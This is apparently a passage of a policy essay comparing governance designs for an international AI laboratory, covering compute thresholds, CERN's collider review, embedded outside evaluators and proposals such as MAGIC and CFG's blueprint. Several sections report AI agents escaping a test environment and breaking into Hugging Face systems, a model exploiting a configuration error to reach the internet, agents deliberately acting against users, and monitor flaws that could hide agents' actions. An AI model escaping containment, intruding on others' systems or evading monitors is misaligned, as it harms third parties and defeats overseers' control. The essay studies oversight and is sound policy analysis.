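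None of this shows the operator what the model is learning. Administrators can usually open users' files, but a training set may contain trillions of tokens, and inspecting the weights doesn't reveal what the model can do. Finding that out requires testing the model, which needs the user's cooperation and testers whom most computing centres don't employ.

The size of the job is a poor guide too. Training an open model with 70 billion weights on another 10 million tokens takes roughly:

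6 × (7 × 10¹⁰ weights) × 10⁷ tokens = 4.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP

That is a little over three GPU-hours on chips as fast as an H100, running at 35% of peak speed. If the team used ten times as much text and made 100 attempts, it would need about 3,300 GPU-hours, a third of the largest award on the UK's beginner route. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would need about 80 million GPU-hours, far more than any of the public centres described earlier lends to one team, so a host that refused only runs above that size would never refuse any.

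Regulators who want to control AI through compute mostly have large runs in mind. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) point out that big clusters are easy to detect, chips are easy to withhold, and computing power is easy to count. But they list small, specialised models with dangerous abilities as a gap in the approach, and recommend leaving small-scale computing alone. They also discuss "privacy-preserving workload monitoring", which would let an operator check certain facts about a job without seeing the user's data. Some of their mechanisms still need basic research, and they warn that monitoring could expose personal data and commercial secrets.

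A host that provides access to models through an interface can see more, since it runs the model and can read the prompts and replies. It can refuse a suspicious request before the model answers.

As a last resort, the host can cancel the job and close the account, which takes seconds. But the team keeps whatever it has already downloaded, including its latest checkpoint, and can continue on rented chips elsewhere. A job that lasts an afternoon may also finish before anyone reads the logs.

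Tests by outsiders have already gone wrong in this way. In August 2026, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that two outside organisations testing its models had found activity that went beyond the intended boundaries. OpenAI attributed this to the test settings and controls, combined with the models' growing abilities. Testers sometimes lower a model's safeguards on purpose to see what it can do without them. The testers identified the incidents themselves, but only after the models had crossed the boundaries.

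### The project in an in-house laboratory

In an in-house laboratory, the team leader asks a manager for permission to run an experiment. The manager, the head of safety, the director and whoever allocates the compute can each refuse. The governing council, where the member governments are represented, is above them. Everyone else below it answers to the director, so a determined director can overrule several objections.

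Companies add tests at set stages. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two levels of dangerous capability. A model at the "High" level could make existing routes to severe harm easier and needs adequate safeguards before release. A model at the "Critical" level could open new routes and also needs safeguards during development. For the hacking project, staff would test the model before, during and after the extra training, and stop if a result exceeded the set limit.

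The people who decide whether a result has crossed the threshold work for the laboratory. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that assesses AI models and companies' claims about their safety, has twice checked such a decision at Anthropic, both times about the danger that AI will speed up AI research. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey that was too small and too crude. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low. But METR thought those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, which is less useful if the company and its reviewer can disagree about whether it has been crossed.

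| Stage | Who can say no at a user facility | Who can say no in an in-house laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Idea | Home institution, research funder | The team's manager |
| Application | Host's reviewers, if they consider safety | Whoever allocates compute, head of safety |
| Rules | Host, through banned subjects in the user agreement | Management, which can also change the rules |
| During the run | Operators, who see the job's size and traffic | Staff, who see test results and the model's activity |
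| Emergency | Host, on its own machines only | Director, for every project at once |
| Above them all | Governments that fund the host | Governing council |

Council delegates can't follow individual experiments, and they learn about most of them from management. They could reserve decisions on the most dangerous kinds for themselves, but they would need advice from someone who doesn't work for the director.

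### CERN's collider review

Before the Large Hadron Collider started in 2008, the CERN Council had to judge whether it might destroy the Earth. Some people feared that its collisions would create microscopic black holes, or strangelets, which are hypothetical lumps of matter that might convert ordinary matter into more strangelets. According to Physics World, two men filed a lawsuit in Hawaii to stop the collider.

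In 2003, a group of independent scientists concluded that the LHC's collisions posed no danger. CERN's management then asked a second group to update the work, according to the announcement of Ellis's talk *The LHC is safe*. The result was *Review of the safety of LHC collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008). Four of the group's five members worked in CERN's theory division and the fifth at an institute in Russia. Their main argument was that the Earth has survived billions of years of cosmic rays, fast particles from space that hit the atmosphere. Some of these have more energy than the LHC's collisions.

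CERN's management commissioned the LHC safety review, and CERN employees wrote most of it. The President of the CERN Council therefore asked for an independent opinion, according to the CERN Scientific Policy Committee's *SPC Report on LSAG Documents*. The committee is made up of 20 outside scientists who advise the Council. Five of them, including a Nobel laureate, examined the review and a companion paper on black holes. The full committee agreed unanimously with their findings, CERN reported, and the LHC went ahead.

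The second opinion was more independent than the first, but not completely. The physicists who wrote it belonged to a field that stood to gain from the LHC, and they checked an existing argument rather than starting again. The review also came out late, in June 2008, a few months before the first beam and after CERN had spent billions on the machine. Refusing then would have been extremely expensive, so a council that wants a real choice has to ask for a second opinion before it pays for the equipment.

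The verdict is still convincing because any physicist can check the cosmic-ray data without having to trust CERN. No similar natural record exists for AI models, so the council of an AI laboratory would have to rely on tests that the laboratory's own staff had probably designed. It would also need a new safety assessment for each generation of models, whereas the collider argument covers every collision weaker than those in the atmosphere.

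### What happened at OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents, models that use software and take many steps on their own, had escaped a test environment and broken into systems at Hugging Face, the company that helped to start BLOOM. According to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, the agents had been getting into one system after another for two months without anyone realising. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) puts the number of agents at around 1,200.

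The agents were taking a cybersecurity test, a kind of check meant to tell management when to stop. Nobody knew about the break-in, so nobody refused permission for it. OpenAI was not an exception, and METR had already counted 44 incidents at the major developers in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR wants independent researchers to lead or at least review the investigation of serious cases.

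OpenAI invited three researchers from the safety nonprofits METR and Redwood Research to investigate. It set the terms, limiting the investigation to the week of the attack on Hugging Face and giving the researchers six days on site. They had far too much material to read by hand, so they gave most of the analysis to AI agents. These mainly ran GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the hacking. The researchers noticed no lies from it but were "not confident we would have detected it". Their 91-page report is still more detailed than OpenAI's own, which covers the whole two months in 38 pages.

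Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's management then paused reinforcement learning for models intended for release for two weeks in August, and kept its largest planned run on hold. It also suspended jobs in its research clusters that let frontier models run code or reach the internet, and let them resume one at a time. Under OpenAI's new procedure, staff are expected to pause an activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is a false alarm. The monitoring software examines a model's activations at every token it produces, and adds an estimated 20% to the compute needed to run the models it covers. A host that lent out bare machines couldn't monitor them this way without looking inside its users' models.

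In September, one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. Training resumed on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The pause lasted 11 days, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments, and it fixed the new flaws they found. Three weeks later, METR and Redwood published weaknesses they had found earlier in the year, including one that could have hidden hundreds of agents' actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had repaired those that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood hadn't checked the repairs.

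The pauses are good evidence that one management can stop a lot of work quickly. But the tighter rules of August didn't prevent the escape in September, and the managers who ordered the pause also decided when it was safe to resume. In November California sued OpenAI. The state's attorney general described the Hugging Face break-in as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. No court has ruled on that claim, though OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

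### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and Sam Altman promised them "employee-like access". This would add a new kind of user to an in-house laboratory, people with another employer who study its models and records from the inside.

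The companies then bargained over the terms. As late as 5 October, both wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish because they feared losing trade secrets, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Ten days later, Anthropic gave six METR employees company computers, office space and roughly the access its own risk teams have. That access excludes customer data, legally privileged information and the architecture of the models, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings. It can require narrow redactions, but METR can publicly disagree with them. Other evaluators get less access, and those on the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers need its approval to publish.

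Anthropic compared its arrangement with METR to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). But bank examiners work for a regulator that has legal powers and that the bank doesn't choose, whereas Anthropic chose METR.

Evaluators' financial ties to laboratories are a further difficulty. Anthropic's first named embedded evaluator was the consulting company Accenture. Anthropic pays Accenture for this work and already runs a joint business group with it, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that nobody who has other significant business with a laboratory should assess it. METR accepts no payment for its reviews, though companies give it free use of their models.

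Redactions can matter as much as a veto. Under an earlier agreement, METR spent 11 weeks studying how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that METR could share its main conclusions freely, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this makes the work harder to check. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended the redactions, saying that the details were commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster. He may well be right about the second point, but a company protecting its lead would say the same, and readers who can't see the evidence can't tell how much each reason counted. Anthropic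 doesn't always use its powers. It redacted nothing from a lighter review by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which it could have vetoed.

OpenAI named its assessors on 16 November: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Depending on the task, they can get unreleased models, checkpoints, source code or training data. The blogger thezvi writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo's six people will stay for four months, that Transluce's first assessment lasts six weeks, and that none of the four groups will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, says that only two of the four seem able to talk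 to employees and none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved approaches Apollo's team, the team has to tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI can also approve the members of some teams, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

OpenAI replied that no standards for this work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. That fairly describes a pilot, but Altman promised employee-like access.

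In October OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Either way, some of their former colleagues will hesitate to talk to an assessor.

Neither company has announced that an evaluator can halt a run. Evaluators can find a fault and usually publish it, but it is up to management to act. The founders of an international laboratory could let evaluators suspend an experiment until the council has considered it. They could also give evaluators their own share of the compute. OpenAI once said it had asked outsiders to check its methods for a set of worst-case tests, rather than run the tests, because few people outside the major laboratories have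 the infrastructure. A public institution could provide that infrastructure.

### One veto or many

Suppose that the hacking project is too dangerous, and that 20 teams consider it, each with an independent 5% chance of wrongly deciding that it is safe. If any team can go ahead alone, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Now suppose that the project is harmless, but 20 governments on a council can each veto it, and each has an independent 5% chance of wrongly doing so. The chance that none of them vetoes it and the project goes ahead is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%.

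These figures assume that everyone judges independently. Real teams read each other's papers and governments consult their allies, so both effects would be weaker. A user facility can also put all 20 teams through one review, which lowers the first figure for teams that can't work without its machine. The review does little to stop a project that needs 3,300 GPU-hours, because a team the host turns away can rent that much elsewhere.

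Supporters of the user facility reasonably reply that outsiders catch mistakes. METR disagreed with Anthropic about a threshold because it could read Anthropic's evidence and had no stake in the answer. Nobody outside a closed laboratory has the model, so a wrong test result may go uncorrected for years. But checking the hacking experiment means repeating it, and every team that repeats it learns how to make such a model. Responsibility is also divided further as more organisations take part. The home institution employs the team, the host supplies the machine and the reviewers approve the science, and each may assume that another has considered the danger.

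An in-house laboratory has clearer responsibility, but it also has a reason to be lenient with itself. Even without shareholders, the director of a public laboratory would have promised results to the member governments, and a long pause would make the next budget harder to win. If the laboratory were also the only place allowed to train frontier models, whoever controlled its council would control a technology that everybody else needed. Sastry and colleagues count this kind of concentration of power among the main risks of governing AI through compute. They also discuss multiparty control, under which a risky training run can start only if several parties agree.

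Multiparty control would suit an international laboratory because its members already distrust each other. The obvious rule is to require most members to approve a dangerous run but let only a few stop one. Applying this rule to every run would block a lot of harmless research, for the reason the 36% figure illustrates, so the council would have to keep the list of dangerous runs short.

### Joint laboratory or extra competitor

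Ho, Barnhart and colleagues observe in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) that governments may be reluctant to regulate AI because developing it quickly brings geopolitical advantages. A joint laboratory might remove that reluctance. If the main rivals built the most advanced models together, none would have to fear falling behind, and the laboratory could pause without giving anyone the lead. Ho and colleagues also suggest, more speculatively, that a share in joint development could persuade states to accept international rules.

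This works only if the joint laboratory replaces the others. If it opened alongside the companies, it would compete with them for chips and engineers, and its published methods would help everyone go faster. If it paused, the companies would keep advancing, and its funders would soon object to paying for idle machines. It might also make the companies less safe by drawing away their safety researchers, a concern Ho and colleagues raise about a joint safety project.

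Voluntary restraint has had a mixed reception. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported Amodei's call in September for a slower pace, while President Trump and Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, disagreed. METR estimates that since October 2025 Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast as before. This figure shows how fast a new laboratory would have to move to keep up, but not whether Amodei's appeal had any effect, because most of the period came before it.

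The joint laboratory could replace the race only if the United States and China were members, since the strongest companies are there. Both would have to stop their companies from training larger models outside it. They could check this partly by counting chips, since a frontier run needs a cluster too big to hide easily. But if training methods keep improving at the rate quoted earlier, a fixed limit of 10²⁶ FLOP would in two years allow a model that takes 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train today. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the cost of training a model of fixed ability falls about tenfold every two years, so the members would have to watch more organisations over time. Each member would also need a large enough share of the results that it would not prefer to restart a national programme.

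A limit on runs outside the laboratory would also make the laboratory easier to fund, because a flat budget could keep up if the members stopped the largest runs from growing. The laboratory therefore can't afford to replace the race until the race ends, and a group of European governments can't end it alone.

Ending the race would also remove the useful pressure on laboratories to match their rivals' promises. Altman, for example, made his promise about evaluators in response to Anthropic's. A laboratory without rivals would not face that pressure, so its members would have to write the evaluators' rights into its founding treaty.

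## Proposals that combine the two designs

Most plans for a joint AI institution let outsiders use some of its resources and reserve others for its own staff. The plans range from a computing service for scientists, with no frontier models of its own, to a guarded laboratory with a legal monopoly on advanced AI.

### EDIRAS, an institute without a campus

The European Commission's Group of Chief Scientific Advisors proposed the plan closest to a pure user facility. According to Science|Business, a news service on research policy, their European Distributed Institute for AI in Science (EDIRAS) would give academics computing power, cloud services, good data and training. The advisers also want public money for specialised tools, including AI models built for scientists. EDIRAS would have sites across Europe instead of one campus.

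Nicole Grobert, the Oxford materials scientist who chairs the group, argued that a distributed institute would give every part of Europe easy access, and that a single building is outdated when people work from home. A Commission source gave another reason, that member states would struggle to agree on a location. Kimmo Koski, who runs Finland's national computing centre, thought expanding existing centres would be cheaper and better than starting from scratch. Holger Hoos, an AI professor in Aachen, wanted a central facility with supercomputers reserved for AI, and worried that the Commission could set up a distributed institute simply by relabelling existing programmes. Grobert replied that EDIRAS would include existing facilities but also invest heavily in new ones.

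Koski and Hoos both have an interest in the outcome. Koski coordinates the consortium that manages LUMI, a European supercomputer that could benefit from the plan, and Hoos helped to found a confederation of AI laboratories with its own plan for a "CERN for AI". They also want the machines for different purposes. Hundreds of small projects can run as well on ten sites as on one, but a single large training run needs its chips close together. EDIRAS would therefore suit scientists who adapt models, but it couldn't train a frontier model unless one site were much larger than the rest.

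The advisers didn't say how much the institute would cost. Hoos's confederation and the robotics association euRobotics had asked for €100 billion over six years, about €17 billion a year. A Commission source expected something more modest, a pilot within Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme, that might be expanded from 2028.

### Borrowing models from companies

Ho and colleagues split the work between two institutions. Their Frontier AI Collaborative would obtain advanced models and widen access to them, especially for people whom commercial developers serve poorly. It could develop models itself, buy access from companies, or pay companies to build what its members need, much as the vaccine alliance Gavi negotiates bulk contracts with drug makers. Their AI Safety Project would recruit leading researchers, give them a lot of compute, and have them study models that companies agree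 to lend.

The Safety Project reverses the usual roles of a user facility. The institution employs the researchers, as in an in-house laboratory, but they study models that belong to companies. This avoids the cost of a frontier training run, but companies may refuse to lend a model for fear that borrowers will copy it or work out how it was made.

To reassure the companies, Ho and colleagues suggest admitting fewer members, limiting what each researcher can see, and reviewing research internally. Like Bucknall and Trager, they think queries are enough for many tests, and they add that interpretability researchers may not need the newest model. They would also offer company safety researchers joint posts, so that the Project wouldn't empty the companies' own safety teams. Several of them worked at Google DeepMind or OpenAI, so they probably describe the companies' worries accurately, but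 a company's idea of adequate access may be narrower than an auditor's.

The Collaborative is useful only if it shares its models. Ho and colleagues would also like it to use them for protection, for example to repair flaws in the software that runs critical infrastructure. A model that can find those flaws can also help an attacker, so the Collaborative would be sharing the kind of model it most needed to guard. Ho and colleagues leave open whether either the Collaborative or the Safety Project would work. They expect some overlap between the two, since the Collaborative would probably do safety research anyway and, with more money, could become a leading Safety Project.

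Sastry and colleagues list four possible aims for a joint project. It could supply compute for any large AI research, train frontier models, build AI for public goods such as clean energy and medicine, or study how to control AI systems. A project that supplies compute is a user facility, while one that trains frontier models needs its own staff to build them. Projects for public goods or safety could take either form.

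They also describe how a joint project could share a model it had trained. People and businesses in the member countries could query the model, or a licensed body in each country could hold the weights. The project might publish the weights once better models were available. They acknowledge that sending weights to several countries safely is extremely hard.

Sastry and colleagues suggest that rival governments could benefit from raising their contributions to a joint project in steps while watching what the others do. The more a government has contributed, the less likely it is to be hiding a project of the same size at home. But Sastry and colleagues warn that there is no wide agreement on how to govern such a joint project.

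### MAGIC, the closed version

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes a laboratory that would be the only one allowed to develop advanced AI. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most work better than people.) Member states would make cloud companies block every other training run above a set size, and the paper suggests 10²⁴ FLOP. This limit was strict even in 2023, since training GPT-4 had taken about 20 times as much computation. It would have banned Apertus, a university model that took six times as much, and an average INCITE award of supercomputer time is enough to exceed it.

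Staff would pass strict background checks and work in separate compartments, on computers cut off from the internet. They could be imprisoned for leaking secrets, and their contracts would stop them from joining similar projects after they left. *Taking control* (2023), which also describes MAGIC, adds regular tests of the laboratory's defences. The laboratory would first try to build models that are as capable as existing ones but provably safe, then slowly make them more capable. If it couldn't prove a model safe, it would stop. Member states would share the results, probably starting with scientific advances such as new medicines.

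Hausenloy and colleagues give a good reason to keep even safety research secret. If the staff found a way to get the same ability from a smaller model, that model would be easier to understand, but anyone who learned the method could use it to make the largest models much more powerful. Hausenloy and colleagues would therefore have the institution vet research before sharing it, including with researchers from member countries.

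Even MAGIC would be partly open to outsiders. Hausenloy and colleagues accept that a single site could slow safety research, and would consider a network of fewer than ten laboratories, each with its own scientific direction. In some versions, outsiders could use a "compute bank" remotely, and researchers elsewhere would continue to work on basic safety problems. MAGIC would therefore have a monopoly on large training runs but not on safety research. Hausenloy and colleagues don't discuss whether governments would accept the ban on outside training, although the plan depends on it.

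*Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed plan for an institution that combines user-facility and in-house work. It was written for CFG, which had earlier estimated the cost at €30–35 billion.

| Plan | Who builds the models | Who gets access | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDIRAS | Researchers at their own institutions | Academic scientists | The Commission, which would have to set it up |
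| AI Safety Project | Companies | The project's own researchers | The project's members and the companies that lend |
| Frontier AI Collaborative | Companies under contract, or its own staff | Member countries and people whom companies serve badly | Its members |
| CFG blueprint | Outside partners and in-house teams | Depends on the model's risk | The director, under a board of member governments |
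| MAGIC | Its own staff | Member states, which share the results | Member states |

### CFG's two tracks

Petropoulos and colleagues model the open track on ARPA, the American defence research agency now called DARPA. An ARPA programme director gets a budget, a deadline and a hard problem, then pays university and company teams to work on the problem. The in-house track is based on the focused research organisation, in which a full-time team works together on one problem.

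The institution would use in-house teams for work that is too sensitive to share, such as cybersecurity advances that could help attackers, and for work that needs the same people for years, such as scaling up a large general model. A programme in the lower security tier would therefore usually go to outside partners but might go to an in-house team. An upper-tier programme would almost always stay in-house, with very little outside collaboration.

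Sensitive in-house work would happen at a central site, while open programmes and several compute hubs could be spread across many countries so that more governments benefit from their funding. To connect the programmes, the institution would employ "systems engineers" who follow all of them and look for practical uses. DARPA devoted 7–9% of its research spending to such staff in 2017.

Each member government would have one seat on a Member Representative Board, with votes weighted partly by how much it paid. The board would appoint the executive director and approve major decisions about scaling up and releasing models, but stay out of daily operations. Two groups of independent experts would advise it. The Mission Alignment Board would audit whether the institution kept to its purpose, and the Scaling and Deployment Board would audit safety and security.

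The founders would be countries of the EU and the European Economic Area, plus the UK, Switzerland and Canada. Full members could vote and use the most sensitive models. Partial members would pay less and get only cloud services and research that isn't sensitive.

The institution would decide how to release each finished model based on the model's risk. It would publish the weights of a low-risk model. If publication were too dangerous, it would license the weights to approved firms, which would help fund the research in return. If licensing were also too dangerous, it would keep the weights and let customers use the model on the institution's machines.

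Licensing looks like the weakest of these arrangements. A licensed model is by definition too dangerous to publish, yet any firm with a copy could leak it, as early recipients of Meta's and Mistral's models probably did. Hosting is safer, and Petropoulos and colleagues expect it could earn more than the research programmes cost. But the most dangerous models might also bring in the most money, and the board that approves their use would represent the governments that would otherwise have to pay for the research.

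### An invented programme

Suppose a security researcher at a Portuguese university wants to build a model that repairs flaws in hospital software. She answers an open call, and the director of research selects her after advice from the Mission Alignment Board. She then spends three months refining her plan with a panel of outside experts. She has to say how much compute and how many people she needs, how to measure success, and when the panel should check her progress. The panel recommends that the programme go ahead.

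The institution's leadership puts the programme in the lower security tier because the model will only repair flaws that software makers have already published. The programme gives grants to university teams in four countries and to a small company that maintains hospital systems. They adapt an open model on one of the compute hubs and publish their results.

In the third year, the model starts finding flaws that nobody knew about. The hospitals are delighted, but an attacker with the same list could shut them down. If she had proposed this at the start, the leadership would probably have put the programme in the upper tier. She would have had a full-time team at the central site, a security officer to support it, and hardly any partners.

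The programme ends after five to seven years, and the institution then decides how to release the model. Anyone could safely download a version that only repairs published flaws. If the model can find new flaws in only one type of hospital system, the institution might license it to the firms that maintain those systems. If it can break into almost any software, hospitals would have to send their code to the institution and get the repairs back.

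### Who sorts the programmes

Under the blueprint, the institution's leadership decides which tier a programme belongs in. The executive director can appoint and dismiss the other four leaders, so in practice the director makes the final decision.

The leadership would have a reason to choose secrecy too often, because a leak from an open programme would embarrass everyone, while few people would notice the collaborations that secrecy had prevented. Petropoulos and colleagues would treat hiding information without a clear security reason as grounds for ending a programme. This rule doesn't help much if the people who choose secrecy also decide what counts as a security reason.

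Governments might instead push for open programmes, because they want research money to reach their own universities and only open programmes can spread it widely. The blueprint keeps governments out of daily decisions partly to stop them from favouring their own industries.

The Scaling and Deployment Board would be well placed to hear appeals against a tier, because it works outside the director's authority and already audits the security rules. A programme director who thought the leadership had closed her work unnecessarily, or a partner who thought an open programme had become dangerous, could ask the board for a review.

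### Whether closed work drains the open track

In-house model building could easily take most of the compute. If experiments took the same share of compute as they did at OpenAI in 2024, building one model the size of Grok 4 would use nearly half the annual capacity of CFG's proposed machine. A model five times larger the next year would need more than twice the machine's annual capacity. The director would have to let the in-house model fall behind or give the partners less time on the machine.

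Petropoulos and colleagues would reserve at least 25% of compute and staff spending for foundational research, such as interpretability and models with provable limits, because they expect resources to shift towards quick results otherwise. An in-house team could meet this minimum while doing all the foundational research in private, so outside partners would need a separate guarantee, perhaps compute hubs that only open programmes may use.

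Closed work could also draw away some of the people the open programmes depend on. If the best models were available only at the central site, good researchers at partner universities would have a strong reason to move there.

### Changing track midway

Petropoulos and colleagues describe the choice of tier as a single decision made after the three-month trial. They also propose preset triggers for tightening the whole institution's rules if AI becomes much more dangerous. The hospital programme would need a faster response that applies only to one project in its third year.

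Closing the programme would be difficult by then. The partners would have copies of the model on their own computers and would have published some of the methods. Some of the researchers might come from countries whose citizens can't get clearance for the upper tier. Others could join the in-house team only by changing employer or going on loan from their current one. At JET, staff on loan earned less than their colleagues, which led to court cases.

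A better arrangement would have safeguards in place before the danger appears. The host could keep the weights of every programme whose risks are uncertain on its own machines and let partners study and change the model there. The grant contract could name a test result at which partners must stop and report, such as the first time the model finds an unknown flaw. The host could then close access within minutes.

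Some partners would refuse these terms because they want to run the model themselves. The host could reserve the terms for subjects such as cybersecurity and biology, where a harmless project can quickly become dangerous. Opening a closed programme later is much easier, since the institution only has to decide that the results are safe to publish.

### RAISE and the argument about the CERN label

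The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) has suggested carrying out its blueprint through the Resource for AI Science in Europe (RAISE), a kind of European research council for AI that the European Commission announced in its 2025 action plan on AI. CFG's *Response to the call for evidence on a European strategy for AI* urged the Commission to give RAISE a central hub with its own research teams, plus ARPA-style programmes across Europe. One part of RAISE would build trustworthy general models, and another would apply AI to fields such as medicine and climate science.

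RAISE could also become the main user of the public share of computing time in the AI gigafactories. Until those open, its teams would work on the smaller AI factories and on rented machines. RAISE would then not have to wait until about 2029 to start, except for work near the frontier.

In an opinion piece for Science|Business, Hoos and Irgens, who lead the board of Hoos's confederation, accuse the Commission of using the popular name "CERN for AI" for initiatives that bear little resemblance to CERN. They describe its AI-for-science plan as largely a bundle of Horizon Europe funding calls, and the gigafactories as a series of supercomputers. Their case against the gigafactories is strong, because private consortia will own them and they have no common research programme.

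Hoos and Irgens were criticising the Commission, but several of their points also apply to CFG's blueprint. They say CERN is based on a treaty, takes only public money, and gives each country both a scientific and a political delegate. The blueprint relies on EU law, accepts money from companies, and has only political representatives on its main board. It comes closer to CERN in putting its in-house researchers in one place and letting visiting scientists take home what they learn.

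Petropoulos and colleagues had already defended these choices. They prefer a joint undertaking, the EU legal form that EuroHPC uses, because a treaty organisation would take years to set up. EuroHPC was operating ten months after the Commission proposed it. Seifert, a blogger who defends the blueprint, counts almost four and a half years between the first public call for CERN in December 1949 and the full ratification of its convention. Petropoulos and colleagues defend the use of delegates by arguing that AI is already political, and that open political control is better than a neutral board with hidden influence. Companies could advise the board but not vote on it.

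The argument about speed is convincing for founding the institution but less so for what comes after. EuroHPC had trouble hiring and had only 36 staff at the end of its 2023 recruitment, whereas CFG's institution would need about 3,000. Petropoulos and colleagues attribute such problems to restrictive hiring rules and an unclear division of powers, and propose different rules. That may work, but no joint undertaking has yet hired on this scale.

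The people who would have to make this case have since changed organisations. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) says in *CFG's Advanced AI programme finds a new home* that it moved its advanced AI work to Arq, a new independent foundation under Max Reddel, who helped to write the blueprint.

Hoos and Irgens want a coalition of EU states and like-minded countries to found the institution themselves, as twelve governments did with CERN. This route would take longer, and frontier AI would advance a long way in four and a half years. But CERN's members commit for at least seven years, longer than the useful life of an AI chip, and a laboratory that has to replace its chips every few years would need a commitment at least that long.
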